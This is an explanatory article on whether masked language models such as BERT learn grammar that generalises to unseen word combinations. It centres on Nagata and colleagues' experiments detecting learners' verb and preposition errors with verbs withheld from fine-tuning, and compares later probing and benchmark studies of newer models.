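# Do masked language models such as BERT learn grammar that extends to word combinations they have never seen?

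## How masked language models learn, and what counts as an unseen combination

BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018, is a language model, a neural network that computes how probable each word is at a given place in a text. It learns by predicting words hidden in ordinary English text from the words on both sides (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Networks that learn this way, including RoBERTa (2019), are called masked language models. The GPT models, and most of the large models in public use today, instead predict the next word from the words before it. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes a shift of research towards next-word models after 2020. Most experiments on BERT's grammar date from 2019 to 2023.

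BERT learns by filling in blanks in text, without being told what a noun or a subject is. Something like grammar helps with this task. For example, the blank in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" should be "are", not "is". But BERT could also get this right from memory, since "keys" and "are" appear together in many sentences. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, define a linguistic abstraction as a representation, such as "noun" or "subject", that goes beyond stored input and allows generalisation. To tell whether a model has learned an abstraction or memorised examples, experimenters test it on word combinations absent from its training text. What these tests show depends heavily on how "absent" is defined.

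### Predicting one hidden word

Suppose the program hides "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Most common words are single tokens, but the tokenizer splits rarer ones into pieces, turning "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". The program then replaces "are" with a special mask symbol.

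The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions). This vector starts as the sum of three parts, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of two input passages it belongs to. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every vector with information from the others, on the left and on the right. The vector at the blank starts with information about only the mask symbol and its place in the input. By the last layer, it also carries information from "keys", "cabinet", "on" and the other tokens.

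An output layer then turns that final vector into a score *s* for every item in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*w* | context) = exp(*s*<sub>w</sub>) / Σ<sub>v</sub> exp(*s*<sub>v</sub>)

The sum in the denominator runs over all 30,000 items. A well-trained model might give "are" a probability of 0.6, "were" 0.2 and "is" 0.01 (these figures are invented). In training, the program compares this distribution with the original word, "are". The lower the probability of "are", the larger the error. The program then slightly changes each of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, in the direction that would have made "are" more probable.

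BERT was trained this way on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The program picked 15% of the tokens at random as targets. It replaced 80% of these with the mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged, so that the network would also learn to handle text without mask symbols. BERT was also trained to decide whether one passage had followed another in the original document.

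BERT uses the same 110 million weights (340 million in BERT-large) for every sentence, and training on any sentence changes them. It keeps no separate copy of its training sentences, so whatever it retains from them, whether word associations or something closer to a rule, is stored in those weights.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen weights

This long first round of training on ordinary text is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is a later round on a small set of examples for one task. Devlin and colleagues add one new output layer to the pretrained network and update all the weights on labelled examples. For a grammar checker, the labels might mark each word as correct or incorrect.

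Experimenters can also freeze some weights, holding them fixed while the others change. If they freeze all of BERT and train only the new output layer, that layer can use only the information already in the pretrained vectors. If they freeze everything except the vector of one new word, training can only move that vector relative to those of the words BERT already has.

Updating all of a model's weights during fine-tuning usually gives the best performance, but the result is harder to interpret. Chang and Bergen leave fine-tuned models out of their survey because these models can learn accidental regularities in the small training set and can lose some of the grammatical information they gained in pretraining. Success after full fine-tuning therefore shows what pretraining and fine-tuning achieve together, and failure does not prove that the pretrained network lacked the knowledge.

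### The grammar behind the tests

A word's part of speech is its grammatical category, such as noun, verb, adjective, adverb or preposition. In "The committee discussed the plan", the noun phrase "the committee" is the subject of the verb and "the plan" is its object.

A transitive verb takes an object directly, as in "discuss it". An intransitive verb does not, and many need a preposition before the noun that completes their meaning, as in "agree with it". Learners of English often mix the two up and write "\*discuss about it" or "\*agree it" (linguists put an asterisk before an ungrammatical example). Meaning is a poor guide, because "talk about the plan" and "discuss the plan" mean nearly the same thing. A learner must learn which class each verb belongs to, and also the pattern that all transitive verbs share, which is that the object follows the verb without a preposition.

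Number agreement has the same two parts. An English verb in the present tense matches its subject in number, so that "the key is" and "the keys are" are correct. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, write the rule as a short equation:

NUMBER(subject) = NUMBER(verb)

To apply the rule of subject-verb agreement, a model has to identify which noun is the subject and whether the subject and verb are singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is the plural "keys", but the noun nearest the verb is the singular "cabinet". A model that stored only the frequencies of two-word strings would learn that "keys are" is more common than "keys is", as Mahowald and colleagues point out, but this would not help it when other words came between the subject and the verb.

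### Surprisal, minimal pairs and probes

Most of the tests read their answer off the model's probabilities. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(*w*) = −log P(*w* | context)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. In the invented figures above, "are" has a surprisal of about 0.7 bits and "is" about 6.6. For a next-word model, the context is all the text before the word. For a masked model, the experimenter hides the word and uses the text on both sides. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) computes surprisal for BERT and RoBERTa this way.

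The standard way to score a whole sentence with a masked model is to hide each token in turn, take the logarithm of its probability given all the others, and add up the results. This sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, explain that this method can make rare words look far more probable than they are when the words are split into several tokens. For example, if "souvenir" is split into "so", "uven" and "ir", the model can easily guess "so" when the other two pieces are visible. Kauf and Ivanova therefore hide the later pieces of the same word along with the target. Many experiments on BERT avoid the problem by testing only words that are single tokens.

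A grammatical sentence can still have a low probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely anyone is to want to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it correctly. People seldom write about several moons rising, so GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next word, assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "\*The moon emerge".

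Researchers can control for the message by using minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical point and otherwise carry the same message, such as "The moon emerges" and "\*The moon emerge". If the model gives the first a higher probability, the message cannot be the reason. The best-known English collection, *BLiMP* (2019), has 67 types of minimal pair with 1,000 pairs of each. Some critics think that minimal pairs make the test too easy for the model, since people can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart. They ask for a single cut-off in probability that separates good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that no such cut-off should exist even for a model with perfect grammar, because the probabilities of messages vary so much. Their reply seems right, though it also means that a minimal pair measures only a preference between two sentences.

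Other researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property from the model's internal vectors. To look for grammatical number, they might collect the vectors that BERT computes for thousands of nouns at its sixth layer, train the probe to sort them into singular and plural, and then test it on other nouns. If it does well, the vectors contain information about number. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that this does not show that BERT uses the information when it fills a blank. A powerful enough probe may also learn the property from its own training examples, in which case its score is weak evidence about BERT.

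### Four senses of "unseen"

Claims that BERT handles "unseen" combinations can mean quite different things, and each leaves a different amount of room for memory.

The weakest sense of "unseen" is *new in fine-tuning*. An error detector built on BERT might learn from examples like "\*We discussed about it" and then have to flag "\*visited in Atlanta", although "visit" appeared in none of its error examples. Nagata, Kimura and Hanawa (2021) ran a test of this kind in *Exploring the Capacity of a Large-scale Masked Language Model*. The detector cannot look up "visit" in its fine-tuning set, but BERT was already familiar with the word from pretraining, typically with its object straight after it, and the test does not prevent BERT from using what it learned there.

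A *new pair* consists of two familiar words that never occurred together in one pretraining sentence. Wei and colleagues give the example "The section adds nothing". "Section" and "adds" may both be common, but if no training sentence contained both, BERT cannot have memorised that they go together. It can still have learned a lot about each word separately, from seeing "section" next to "is" and "has", and "adds" after "it" and "she". To apply that knowledge to the new pair, it needs something that connects the two words, such as the property of being singular. Experimenters need the whole pretraining text to check that a pair is absent. The book collection used to train the original BERT is not public, so Wei and colleagues trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia alone.

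An *invented word* never appears in the pretraining text. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children could form the plural "wugs" from "wug", a word they had never heard. Kim and Smolensky adapted this idea to BERT in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, using spare tokens in its vocabulary as the new words. The experimenter teaches BERT one token, "blick", in a sentence like "The blick", and another, "dax", in a sentence like "They dax". BERT should then prefer "blick" in "I went to a ___" and "dax" in "I ___ with some friends". The teaching step changes only the vectors of the two new tokens. According to *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), this technique goes back to connectionist work of the 1990s, in which researchers added a new unit to a trained network and adjusted only that unit. BERT can remember the new word only from the one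 or two sentences that taught it, and those share no other words with the test sentences. It can still draw on what it learned about other words, however, because the new vector may end up close to the vectors of familiar nouns.

In a *new pattern*, the test sentence has a different structure from any in which the taught word has appeared. Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020), in *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, illustrate this with verbs of giving, which allow two word orders. Someone who hears "I daxed the tennis racket to my friend" will expect "I daxed my friend the tennis racket" to be good English too, but not "I daxed my friend for the tennis racket". Similarly, after "The girl daxed the ball", English speakers accept the passive "The ball was daxed by the girl". The model has to connect one structure with another, so it is not enough to know that "dax" is a verb or to repeat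 the structure of the taught sentence. It may have learned that connection from "give" and "send", which occur in both structures. However, a model that favoured one structure for every unfamiliar verb would get some of the answers right without connecting the two, so a good design tests both directions and includes structures that the verb should not allow.

### Three accounts of what BERT has learned

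On the *item-specific account*, BERT relies on facts about particular words and the words they appear with. Wei and colleagues compare the extreme version to a lookup table. For "The section ___ nothing", the table has no entry linking "section" to "add" or "adds", so the model has to use something else, such as whichever form is more common overall. Over a balanced set of new pairs, it would do no better than chance. It could not handle an invented word outside the sentences that taught it. BERT should still succeed on combinations that are new only in fine-tuning, because it could have learned all the relevant facts about each verb in pretraining.

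On the *rule account*, BERT sorts words into categories such as "singular noun" and applies the same rules to every word in a category. In its ideal form, this account predicts that BERT handles new pairs as well as old ones and that word frequency makes no difference. Wei and colleagues also describe a version in which the rule is correct but the model sometimes puts a word in the wrong category, most often a rare word for which it had little evidence. Such a model would make mistakes with rare verbs, and its agreement errors would occur on words whose number it had wrong. Frequency effects therefore rule out the ideal form but do not on their own refute the rule account.

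In the *exemplar account*, a category is only a collection of remembered instances, and a new item belongs to it to the degree that it resembles them (Houghton and Kapatsinski, *Exemplars in Disguise*, 2026). A robin seems more of a bird than a chicken does because it is more similar to most of the birds people have met. On this view, "blick" behaves like a noun because its vector lies near those of "dog", "shop" and other words that occur after "the". Like the rule account, the exemplar account predicts success on new pairs and invented words, but with better results for words with many close neighbours than for words with few. According to *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), exemplar-based generalisation uses every available feature of the new item, while rule-based generalisation uses only a few. If BERT followed a pure agreement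 rule, its choice of verb form would depend only on whether "section" is singular or plural, not on whether sections are the sort of thing that usually adds something.

This makes the item-specific account the easiest of the three to reject. A model that does well on invented words is not just retrieving memorized combinations, but it may still be relying on resemblance to familiar words. Kim and Smolensky note that BERT could pass their own test by analogy with a single familiar word, without representing the category. Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, take the middle position that BERT's weights hold a compressed summary of its training examples, which can produce behaviour that looks like the use of categories.

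In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) look instead at the order of learning. A learner that builds on abstractions should treat verbs of one class alike before it picks up each verb's peculiarities, while one that builds on exemplars should pick up the peculiarities first. Their model is GPT-2, but the reasoning would carry over to a masked model. Houghton and Kapatsinski object that the order depends on how strongly a learner reacts to single observations, so a learner that only memorises could show either order. They also doubt that the question is well defined for such networks, because the same weights encode how an individual word behaves and how its class behaves.

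## Fine-tuning BERT to find errors with verbs missing from its examples

Grammatical error detection means marking the wrong words in a text, without necessarily correcting them. It offers a simple test of how BERT handles combinations that do not appear in its fine-tuning examples, such as errors with new verbs. Nagata and colleagues reported this test in a 2021 preprint, a larger 2022 conference study and a 2023 journal version.

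BERT is not an obvious choice for finding learners' errors, because its pretraining text comes from books and Wikipedia, where such errors are rare. Even learners' correct sentences often contain phrases that native speakers would not use. Other researchers had already improved error detectors by building them on BERT, but had not explained why this worked. Nagata and colleagues investigated why by varying the number of training examples. A network learning from scratch what a preposition error is would probably need thousands of examples, but one that had already learned the relevant grammar might need only a handful to learn which departures from it to flag.

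### How the detector labels each word

The detector gives every word in a sentence one label. For real learners' essays, the labels are C for "correct" and E for "erroneous". A new output layer multiplies BERT's final vector for the word, *b* (768 numbers), by a matrix of weights *W*, which gives one score per label. After softmax, the word gets the most probable label:

label = argmax softmax(*W b*)

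If the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, the detector uses only the first piece's vector. That vector carries information from the whole sentence, so the label for "about" in "\*We discussed about it" can depend on "discussed".

Fine-tuning adjusts both *W* and all of BERT's weights. Nagata and colleagues trained the model for up to 50 passes through the essay examples and kept the version that did best on a separate development set. They repeated each training run five times with different random starting points and reported the averages.

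### Precision, recall and F1

The share of words labelled correctly is a poor measure of an error detector, because most words in an essay are fine. In the largest essay collection, learners got about one word in ten wrong, so a detector that labelled every word "correct" would be right about 90% of the time and would never find an error.

Researchers therefore count true positives (TP), which are errors that the detector flags; false positives (FP), which are correct words that it flags; and false negatives (FN), which are errors that it misses. From these they compute two measures:

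precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged words that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the detector flags. A cautious detector can have high precision and low recall, and one that flags nearly everything has the reverse. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, an average of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, it is only 0.18.

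The best BERT detector that Nagata and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.628 and a recall of 0.455 (an F1 of about 0.53) on the largest collection. The test essays contained 4,374 errors, so it found roughly 1,990 of them and raised about 1,180 false alarms. Better detectors existed at the time. Nagata and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yuan and others, who used larger models and reached a precision of 0.757 and a recall of 0.480 with BERT, and 0.821 and 0.505 with ELECTRA, which is pretrained to spot words that another network has swapped into a text. All of these detectors missed about half of the errors. BERT's results are interesting because it needed so few examples to achieve them.

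### Results on learners' essays

Nagata and colleagues used four collections of English learners' writing in which annotators had marked the errors. The table gives the size of each training set.

| Collection | Writers | Training sentences | Marked errors | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCE | Candidates for the First Certificate in English exam | 27,380 | 41,277 | 9.5 |
| NUCLE | Students at the National University of Singapore | 16,969 | 38,723 | 8.9 |
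| BEA-2019, level A | Beginners | 9,244 | 24,520 | 15.2 |
| BEA-2019, level B | Intermediate learners | 11,410 | 20,580 | 9.9 |
| BEA-2019, level C | Advanced learners | 9,410 | 8,649 | 4.8 |
| ICNALE, part-time jobs | Learners in Asia | 12,163 | 2,439 | 1.2 |
| ICNALE, smoking | Learners in Asia | 12,312 | 2,342 | 1.2 |

The ICNALE figures are low because annotators marked only preposition errors. Each ICNALE essay responds to one of two statements, that college students should have a part-time job or that restaurants should ban smoking.

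The researchers drew training sets of 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 sentences from each collection, as far as its size allowed, and also used the whole collection. They trained three detectors on each set: BERT with full fine-tuning, BERT with its own weights frozen so that only *W* could change, and a BiLSTM in place of BERT. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time in both directions and keeps a running memory of what it has read.

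Nagata and colleagues describe the BiLSTM as a method without a language model, which overstates its contrast with BERT. A short Japanese paper by the same three researchers, 木村, 永田 and 塙 (2022), *大規模マスク言語モデルの文法誤り認識能力*, reports that the network used pretrained word vectors, along with character vectors that a small language model had learned from news text. The BiLSTM therefore had some pretraining, though much less than BERT.

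BERT still needed far less training data than the BiLSTM. On FCE, it needed 500 sentences or fewer to match the F1 that the BiLSTM reached with all 27,380. On ICNALE, it needed 300 to 500. In their abstract, Nagata and colleagues give the more cautious figure of 5 to 10% of the training data. BERT's scores rose steeply at first and then flattened between 1,000 and 3,000 sentences, while the BiLSTM's kept rising slowly up to the full training set. The curves had the same shape for beginners and advanced learners, although the scores differed.

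The two networks differed most in recall. Both became more precise with more examples, but only BERT quickly began to find more of the errors, while the BiLSTM still missed most of them.

The researchers also broke down recall on FCE by type of error. BERT learned to detect spelling errors almost at once, as expected of a network pretrained on billions of correctly spelled words. It also improved sharply on determiners and noun number, the types that include "\*I am student" and "\*an evidence". Detecting these errors requires knowing that "student" is a countable noun and "evidence" is not. A few hundred marked sentences cannot teach this for every English noun, so BERT must have learned most of it in pretraining. 木村 and colleagues report that BERT fine-tuned on 500 sentences had higher recall for most error types than the BiLSTM trained on the full set.

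To check whether a small training set worked well only because the test essays answered the same question as the training essays, the researchers trained detectors on the smoking essays and tested them on the essays about part-time jobs. BERT again needed only 300 to 500 sentences to match the fully trained BiLSTM, so what it had learned was not tied to the vocabulary of one topic.

Frozen BERT did badly on every collection. In the preprint, its precision or its recall improved with more examples, but never both. Nagata and colleagues suggest that the detector had too few adjustable weights to learn such varied errors. With two labels, *W* contains only 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in all of BERT-base. A single layer can only draw one straight boundary through the space of BERT's vectors, and errors evidently do not all lie on one side of such a boundary. The vectors may still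 contain the information needed to detect errors, but in a form that a single layer cannot easily use. In 2019, Bell and colleagues improved error detection by feeding frozen BERT vectors into a larger trained network.

### Planting errors in newspaper sentences

Learners' essays cannot be used to test whether a detector copes with new verbs, because the same common verbs appear in both the training and the test essays. Nagata and colleagues therefore created errors artificially. They took sentences of 4 to 25 tokens from the *New York Times* of 1998 to 2000 and parsed them with spaCy, a program that labels each word's part of speech and identifies each verb's subject and object. A second program used the parse to insert one error into each sentence.

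They chose five types of error that are common in the ICNALE essays and that a program can produce:

| Error type | Correct | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional infinitive | a book to read | \*a book for read |
| Subject verb | To learn English is difficult. | \*Learn English is difficult. |
| Preposition + subject | The restaurant serves good food. | \*In the restaurant serves good food. |
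| Transitive verb + preposition | We discussed it. | \*We discussed about it. |
| Intransitive verb + object | We agree with it. | \*We agree it. |

To make a "preposition + subject" error, the program finds the subject in the parse and puts a preposition before the whole noun phrase. For "transitive verb + preposition", it finds a verb with a direct object and inserts the preposition before the object, so that "discuss the matter" becomes "\*discuss about the matter". It picks the preposition at random from "at", "about", "to", "in" and "with". For the prepositional infinitive, it always replaces "to" with "for". For "intransitive verb + object", it removes the preposition that the verb needs.

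The two types that depend on the class of the verb use only selected verbs, and no verb appears in both lists:

| | Verbs in the training errors | Verbs in the test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | answer, attend, discuss, inhabit, mention, oppose, resemble | approach, consider, enter, marry, obey, reach, visit |
| Intransitive | agree, belong, disagree, relate | apply, graduate, listen, specialize, worry |

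The smallest training set had two sentences for each error type, or ten in all. The researchers doubled this repeatedly, up to 1,024 sentences per type. The test set was always the same 1,200 sentences, with 200 for each error type and 200 without an error. The task was also harder than on the essays because the detector had to identify the type of error, choosing among six labels, one for each type and one for "correct".

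A few of the test verbs may have appeared in training sentences for other error types, such as sentences with a faulty infinitive. They never appeared there in an erroneous phrase, and the smallest training sets contained none of them.

### From "discussed about" to "visited in Atlanta"

After training on phrases such as "\*discussed about" and "\*mention in", the detector flagged "\*visited in Atlanta" in the test set, although its training data contained no errors with "visit". It also flagged "\*specialized environmental litigation", where "in" is missing, after training on phrases such as "\*belongs Lon's grandmother" and "\*were related drugs". The training and test phrases share hardly any words.

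To find the test errors, the detector has to recognise that a verb such as "visit" needs a direct object and that a preposition has come between the verb and that object. It could not succeed by memorising the training verbs, since none of them occurs in a test error. Flagging every preposition after a verb would give very low precision, because the test sentences contain many correct combinations of verb and preposition. Even "visited in" is sometimes correct, as in "the cousins she visited in Atlanta".

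BERT recognised some errors after only two or four training examples of each type. With eight, it found more than half of the "preposition + subject" errors at a precision of 0.800, which puts its F1 above 0.61. With 16 examples of each type, or 80 training sentences in total, 木村 and colleagues report an F1 above 0.8 both for this type and for "transitive verb + preposition".

The result for "preposition + subject" is also impressive, although it does not involve new verbs. English sentences often begin with a prepositional phrase, as in "In the restaurant, waiters serve good food," so a detector cannot flag every sentence that starts with "in". It has to detect that "serves" has no subject in "\*In the restaurant serves good food." The subject can be almost any noun phrase and does not always come first, so eight examples cover only a tiny part of the possibilities.

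BERT learned "intransitive verb + object" more slowly than any other error type. Nagata and colleagues do not explain why, but the verb lists suggest two possible reasons. The training errors cover only four intransitive verbs, compared with seven transitive ones. Several of the intransitive verbs can also take an object, as in "apply the paint" or "relate a story", so an object after them is weaker evidence of a mistake. The error may also be harder to learn because it consists of a missing word. In "\*discussed about it", the detector can label the superfluous "about", but in "\*agree it" no remaining word is wrong in itself.

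### Back to real essays

Nagata and colleagues then tested the newspaper-trained detectors on the ICNALE essays, in which they had labelled the five error types by hand. The detectors scored much lower than on the newspaper test set, and training them on more than about eight *New York Times* sentences per error type made almost no difference.

They suggest several causes. A learner's sentence often contains more than one error, sometimes of different types, whereas each training sentence had exactly one. Errors are also much rarer in the essays. Five in six sentences in the newspaper test set contained an error, while the ICNALE test essays had only about one preposition error per five sentences, and not all of these belonged to the five types.

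For any detector, precision can fall sharply just because errors are rarer. On the newspaper test set, a hypothetical detector that finds 80% of errors and raises a false alarm in 5% of correct sentences would flag 800 real errors and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of 0.99. On 1,200 essay sentences of which only 60 contained an error, it would find 48 errors and raise 57 false alarms. Its precision would be 0.46, although its recall and false-alarm rate had not changed. The drop on real essays therefore does not show that BERT failed to generalise to the new verbs. But the high scores on planted errors are a poor guide to how useful the same detector would be to a teacher.

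For practical use, Nagata and colleagues recommend having people mark errors in a small number of sentences, perhaps 1,000, from essays on the same topic, since BERT improves little with more. They also point out that if a detector identifies the type of error, it can show the learner an explanation, for example that transitive verbs take a direct object and no preposition.

### What Nagata and colleagues conclude

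Nagata and colleagues' first conclusion is that during pretraining, BERT acquires a good knowledge of the grammar needed to detect certain types of error. They argue that it would be hard to detect "preposition + subject" errors after so few examples without something like the notions of a verb and a subject. They make the same argument about transitive and intransitive verbs. In the Japanese paper, they add that a detector must also know which class each verb belongs to, since the fine-tuning examples could not show that "visit" is transitive.

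They changed the wording of their second conclusion, which is about fine-tuning. In the 2022 abstract, they wrote that the detector can "transform the knowledge into error detection rules". In the journal version, Kimura, Nagata and Hanawa (2023), *Exploring how well Large-scale Masked Language Models can Recognize Grammatical Errors*, they wrote instead that the detector can use its knowledge to judge whether a word is right or wrong. They had also been careful about the first conclusion in the preprint, where they wrote that BERT has "grammar-like knowledge".

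The later wording fits the evidence better. The experiments measure which words the detector labels as errors, but they don't directly show how it decides. They also show that a few dozen examples are enough for BERT to connect errors with "discuss" and "mention" to errors with "visit", and that it could not have done so without information from pretraining. That information could be categories such as "transitive verb", but a detector could also reach these scores by simpler means.

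Nagata and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Mita and Yanaka examined a similar question using an error-correction network not built on BERT. The network learned to detect the target errors in artificial sentences, but Mita and Yanaka concluded that it had not acquired the underlying grammar for any error type except word order. Nagata and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because some of the artificial errors were too easy to locate. For example, adjectives wrongly used as adverbs nearly always came at the end of the sentence. Similar regularities could also make the errors planted in the newspaper sentences easier to detect.

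### Error detection with newer models

Recent research on error detection mostly concerns models that predict the next word. These models are far larger than BERT, and users can ask them directly whether a sentence is correct, without fine-tuning. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 of them, released between May 2024 and June 2026, in 30 languages. For each language, professional linguists wrote sentences meant to trick the models, and the researchers selected the 100 hardest, half of which contained an error. The models had to answer yes or no when asked whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

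Burkert and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which also counts true negatives (TN), the correct sentences that a model lets pass:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect detector scores 1, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored above 0.3, and the top score was 0.36. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the wrong sentences but also 42% of the correct ones. More than half of the 53 models scored at or below chance.

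These scores are a poor guide to how well the models detect everyday mistakes, because the researchers chose the sentences for their difficulty. On ordinary errors written by the same linguists but not selected for difficulty, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest. Current models can therefore detect common errors well in many languages without any training examples, which BERT could not do.

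Some of the hard sentences resemble the errors that Nagata and colleagues studied. In Czech, the verb *vyvarovat se* ("avoid") requires the genitive case, but people sometimes use the dative, as they would with *vyhnout se*, which means nearly the same thing. English learners make a similar mistake when they say "\*discuss about" on the model of "talk about". Of the five models the linguists tested their sentences on, three accepted the Czech error and three accepted a Fijian sentence that used *kana*, the intransitive verb for "eat", where the transitive *kania* was needed.

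The models missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. Burkert and colleagues think this is partly because native speakers make many of these mistakes themselves, so the models have often seen them in their training text and treat them as normal. This is plausible for models that learn grammar from usage, including BERT. However, the study does not test generalisation as the verb experiment does, because the models had no examples to generalise from and the researchers did not check whether the words or phrases were new to them.

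When people ask such models to correct a text instead of judging it, the models can instead change too much. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did this on the BEA-2019 essays until researchers gave it many sentences at once and limited it to a fixed list of error types. These changes raised its precision by about 21 points. The best prompted system in that study was as precise as the leading fine-tuned one, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, at about 82%. It scored only 0.38 points lower on F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Fine-tuning on thousands of marked sentences, the standard method when Nagata and colleagues did their work, therefore no longer gives much advantage on this test.

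Other researchers have tested detectors on whole kinds of error, not just verbs, that were missing from their training examples. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from news text and books and randomly damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five stray words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling a stretch of five words. They then froze six versions of the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models and trained a linear probe to tell the damaged sentences from the originals.

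Learners and native speakers rarely make errors like these, but the probe still worked on three English test collections, including BLiMP, which contains agreement errors and other specific violations. It separated correct sentences from incorrect ones better than the models' own probabilities did. It also worked on other languages without further training. For Swedish, with the larger Gemma model, it scored a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. The probe was worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it had learned something closer to grammar than to general oddness.

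Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, separated the error types by using 40 sets of sentences from BLiMP, each covering one specific contrast. They fitted a probe to one set and tested it on all the others. Their simple probe averages the vectors of the grammatical sentences and those of the ungrammatical ones, then sorts new sentences along the direction given by the difference between the two averages. They counted a probe as successful if it beat a control probe with shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points.

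Success depended heavily on model size. Under 8% of the combinations of training and test set succeeded in Pythia-14m, which has 14 million weights, compared with 94% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. Excluding combinations where both sets covered the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points on average across the 25 models, although the probes were more accurate on those combinations.

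These results contrast with the failure of frozen BERT, where one linear layer could not find learners' errors in the model's vectors. The tasks differ, since Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim judge whole sentences and do not have to locate the wrong word. Neither study includes a masked model. But size probably accounts for part of the difference, because the probes did poorly in small models and BERT-base has only 110 million weights. Errors also seem to be easy to detect in large models' vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction of variation in a set of error-related vectors works as an error detector by itself, according to *Encode Errors* (2026).

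Neither probing study withholds particular verbs, so neither repeats the test in which BERT was fine-tuned on errors like "discussed about" and tested on errors like "visited in Atlanta". Li and Kim checked whether their probes were merely separating probable sentences from improbable ones. They fitted new probes on ungrammatical sentences that the model rated as probable and grammatical sentences that it rated as improbable. A probe that relied on probability should then have fallen to chance on new sentences, but accuracy dropped by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models.

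## Other ways an error detector could succeed

BERT flagged "\*visited in Atlanta" after fine-tuning on errors involving other verbs, and Nagata and colleagues argue that it could hardly have done so without something like the notion of a transitive verb. The result rules out a detector that memorised the verbs in its training errors, but not detectors that reach the same scores with much less grammar.

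### Flagging improbable words

BERT saw "visit" during pretraining, so it presumably gives "in" a low probability in "They visited ___ Atlanta". Fine-tuning may have taught the detector only to flag improbable words. It could learn this from "\*discussed about" and apply it to "visit" or any other verb without further training.

The detector reads the whole sentence with "in" visible, so it never has to guess that word. But its vector for a visible word probably carries much the same information as its vector for a hidden one. Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection* that BERT got a little practice at judging visible words in pretraining, when the program replaced 1.5% of all tokens with random ones and BERT had to recover the originals.

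BERT's vectors help to locate wrong words. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) introduced errors of one type at a time into half of 10,000 sentences, froze BERT, and trained a small classifier to tell the sentences with errors from the intact ones. The classifier gives each word a weight, and its training labels didn't show where the errors were. Still, the error was among the two most heavily weighted words 79.3% of the time with BERT's best layers, against 48.6% with its input vectors, which carry no information from the other words.

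The next table shows how a detector could use improbability. All its figures are invented.

| Sentence | Hidden word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | The word's average surprisal in correct text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \*They visited in Atlanta. | in | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| She wrote to the cousins she visited in Atlanta. | in | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| They visited sunny Atlanta. | sunny | 0.002 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

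A detector that flags every word above 5 bits catches the error in the first sentence and accepts the correct "visited in" in the second. It can therefore handle correct verb-preposition combinations in the test set. However, it wrongly flags "sunny" in the third sentence, which contains no error.

Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, explain why low probability is a poor sign of error. Every deal in a game of bridge is fantastically improbable, but no deal is odd, because all the others are just as improbable. In the same way, "I was born in ___, a small village" leaves room for thousands of improbable names, while in "I was born in New ___ City" anything but "York" is strange. They therefore measure how far the more probable words exceed the actual one:

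oddballness(*w*) = Σ<sub>v</sub> max(0, P(*v*) − P(*w*))

A word with a probability of 0.01 has an oddballness of 0 if 99 other words are equally probable, and 0.98 if a single other word has the remaining 0.99. Graliński and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to detect errors in the FCE essays, and reached an F0.5 of 33.4 when they flagged words by low probability and 35.8 when they flagged them by oddballness. They used marked errors only to set the threshold.

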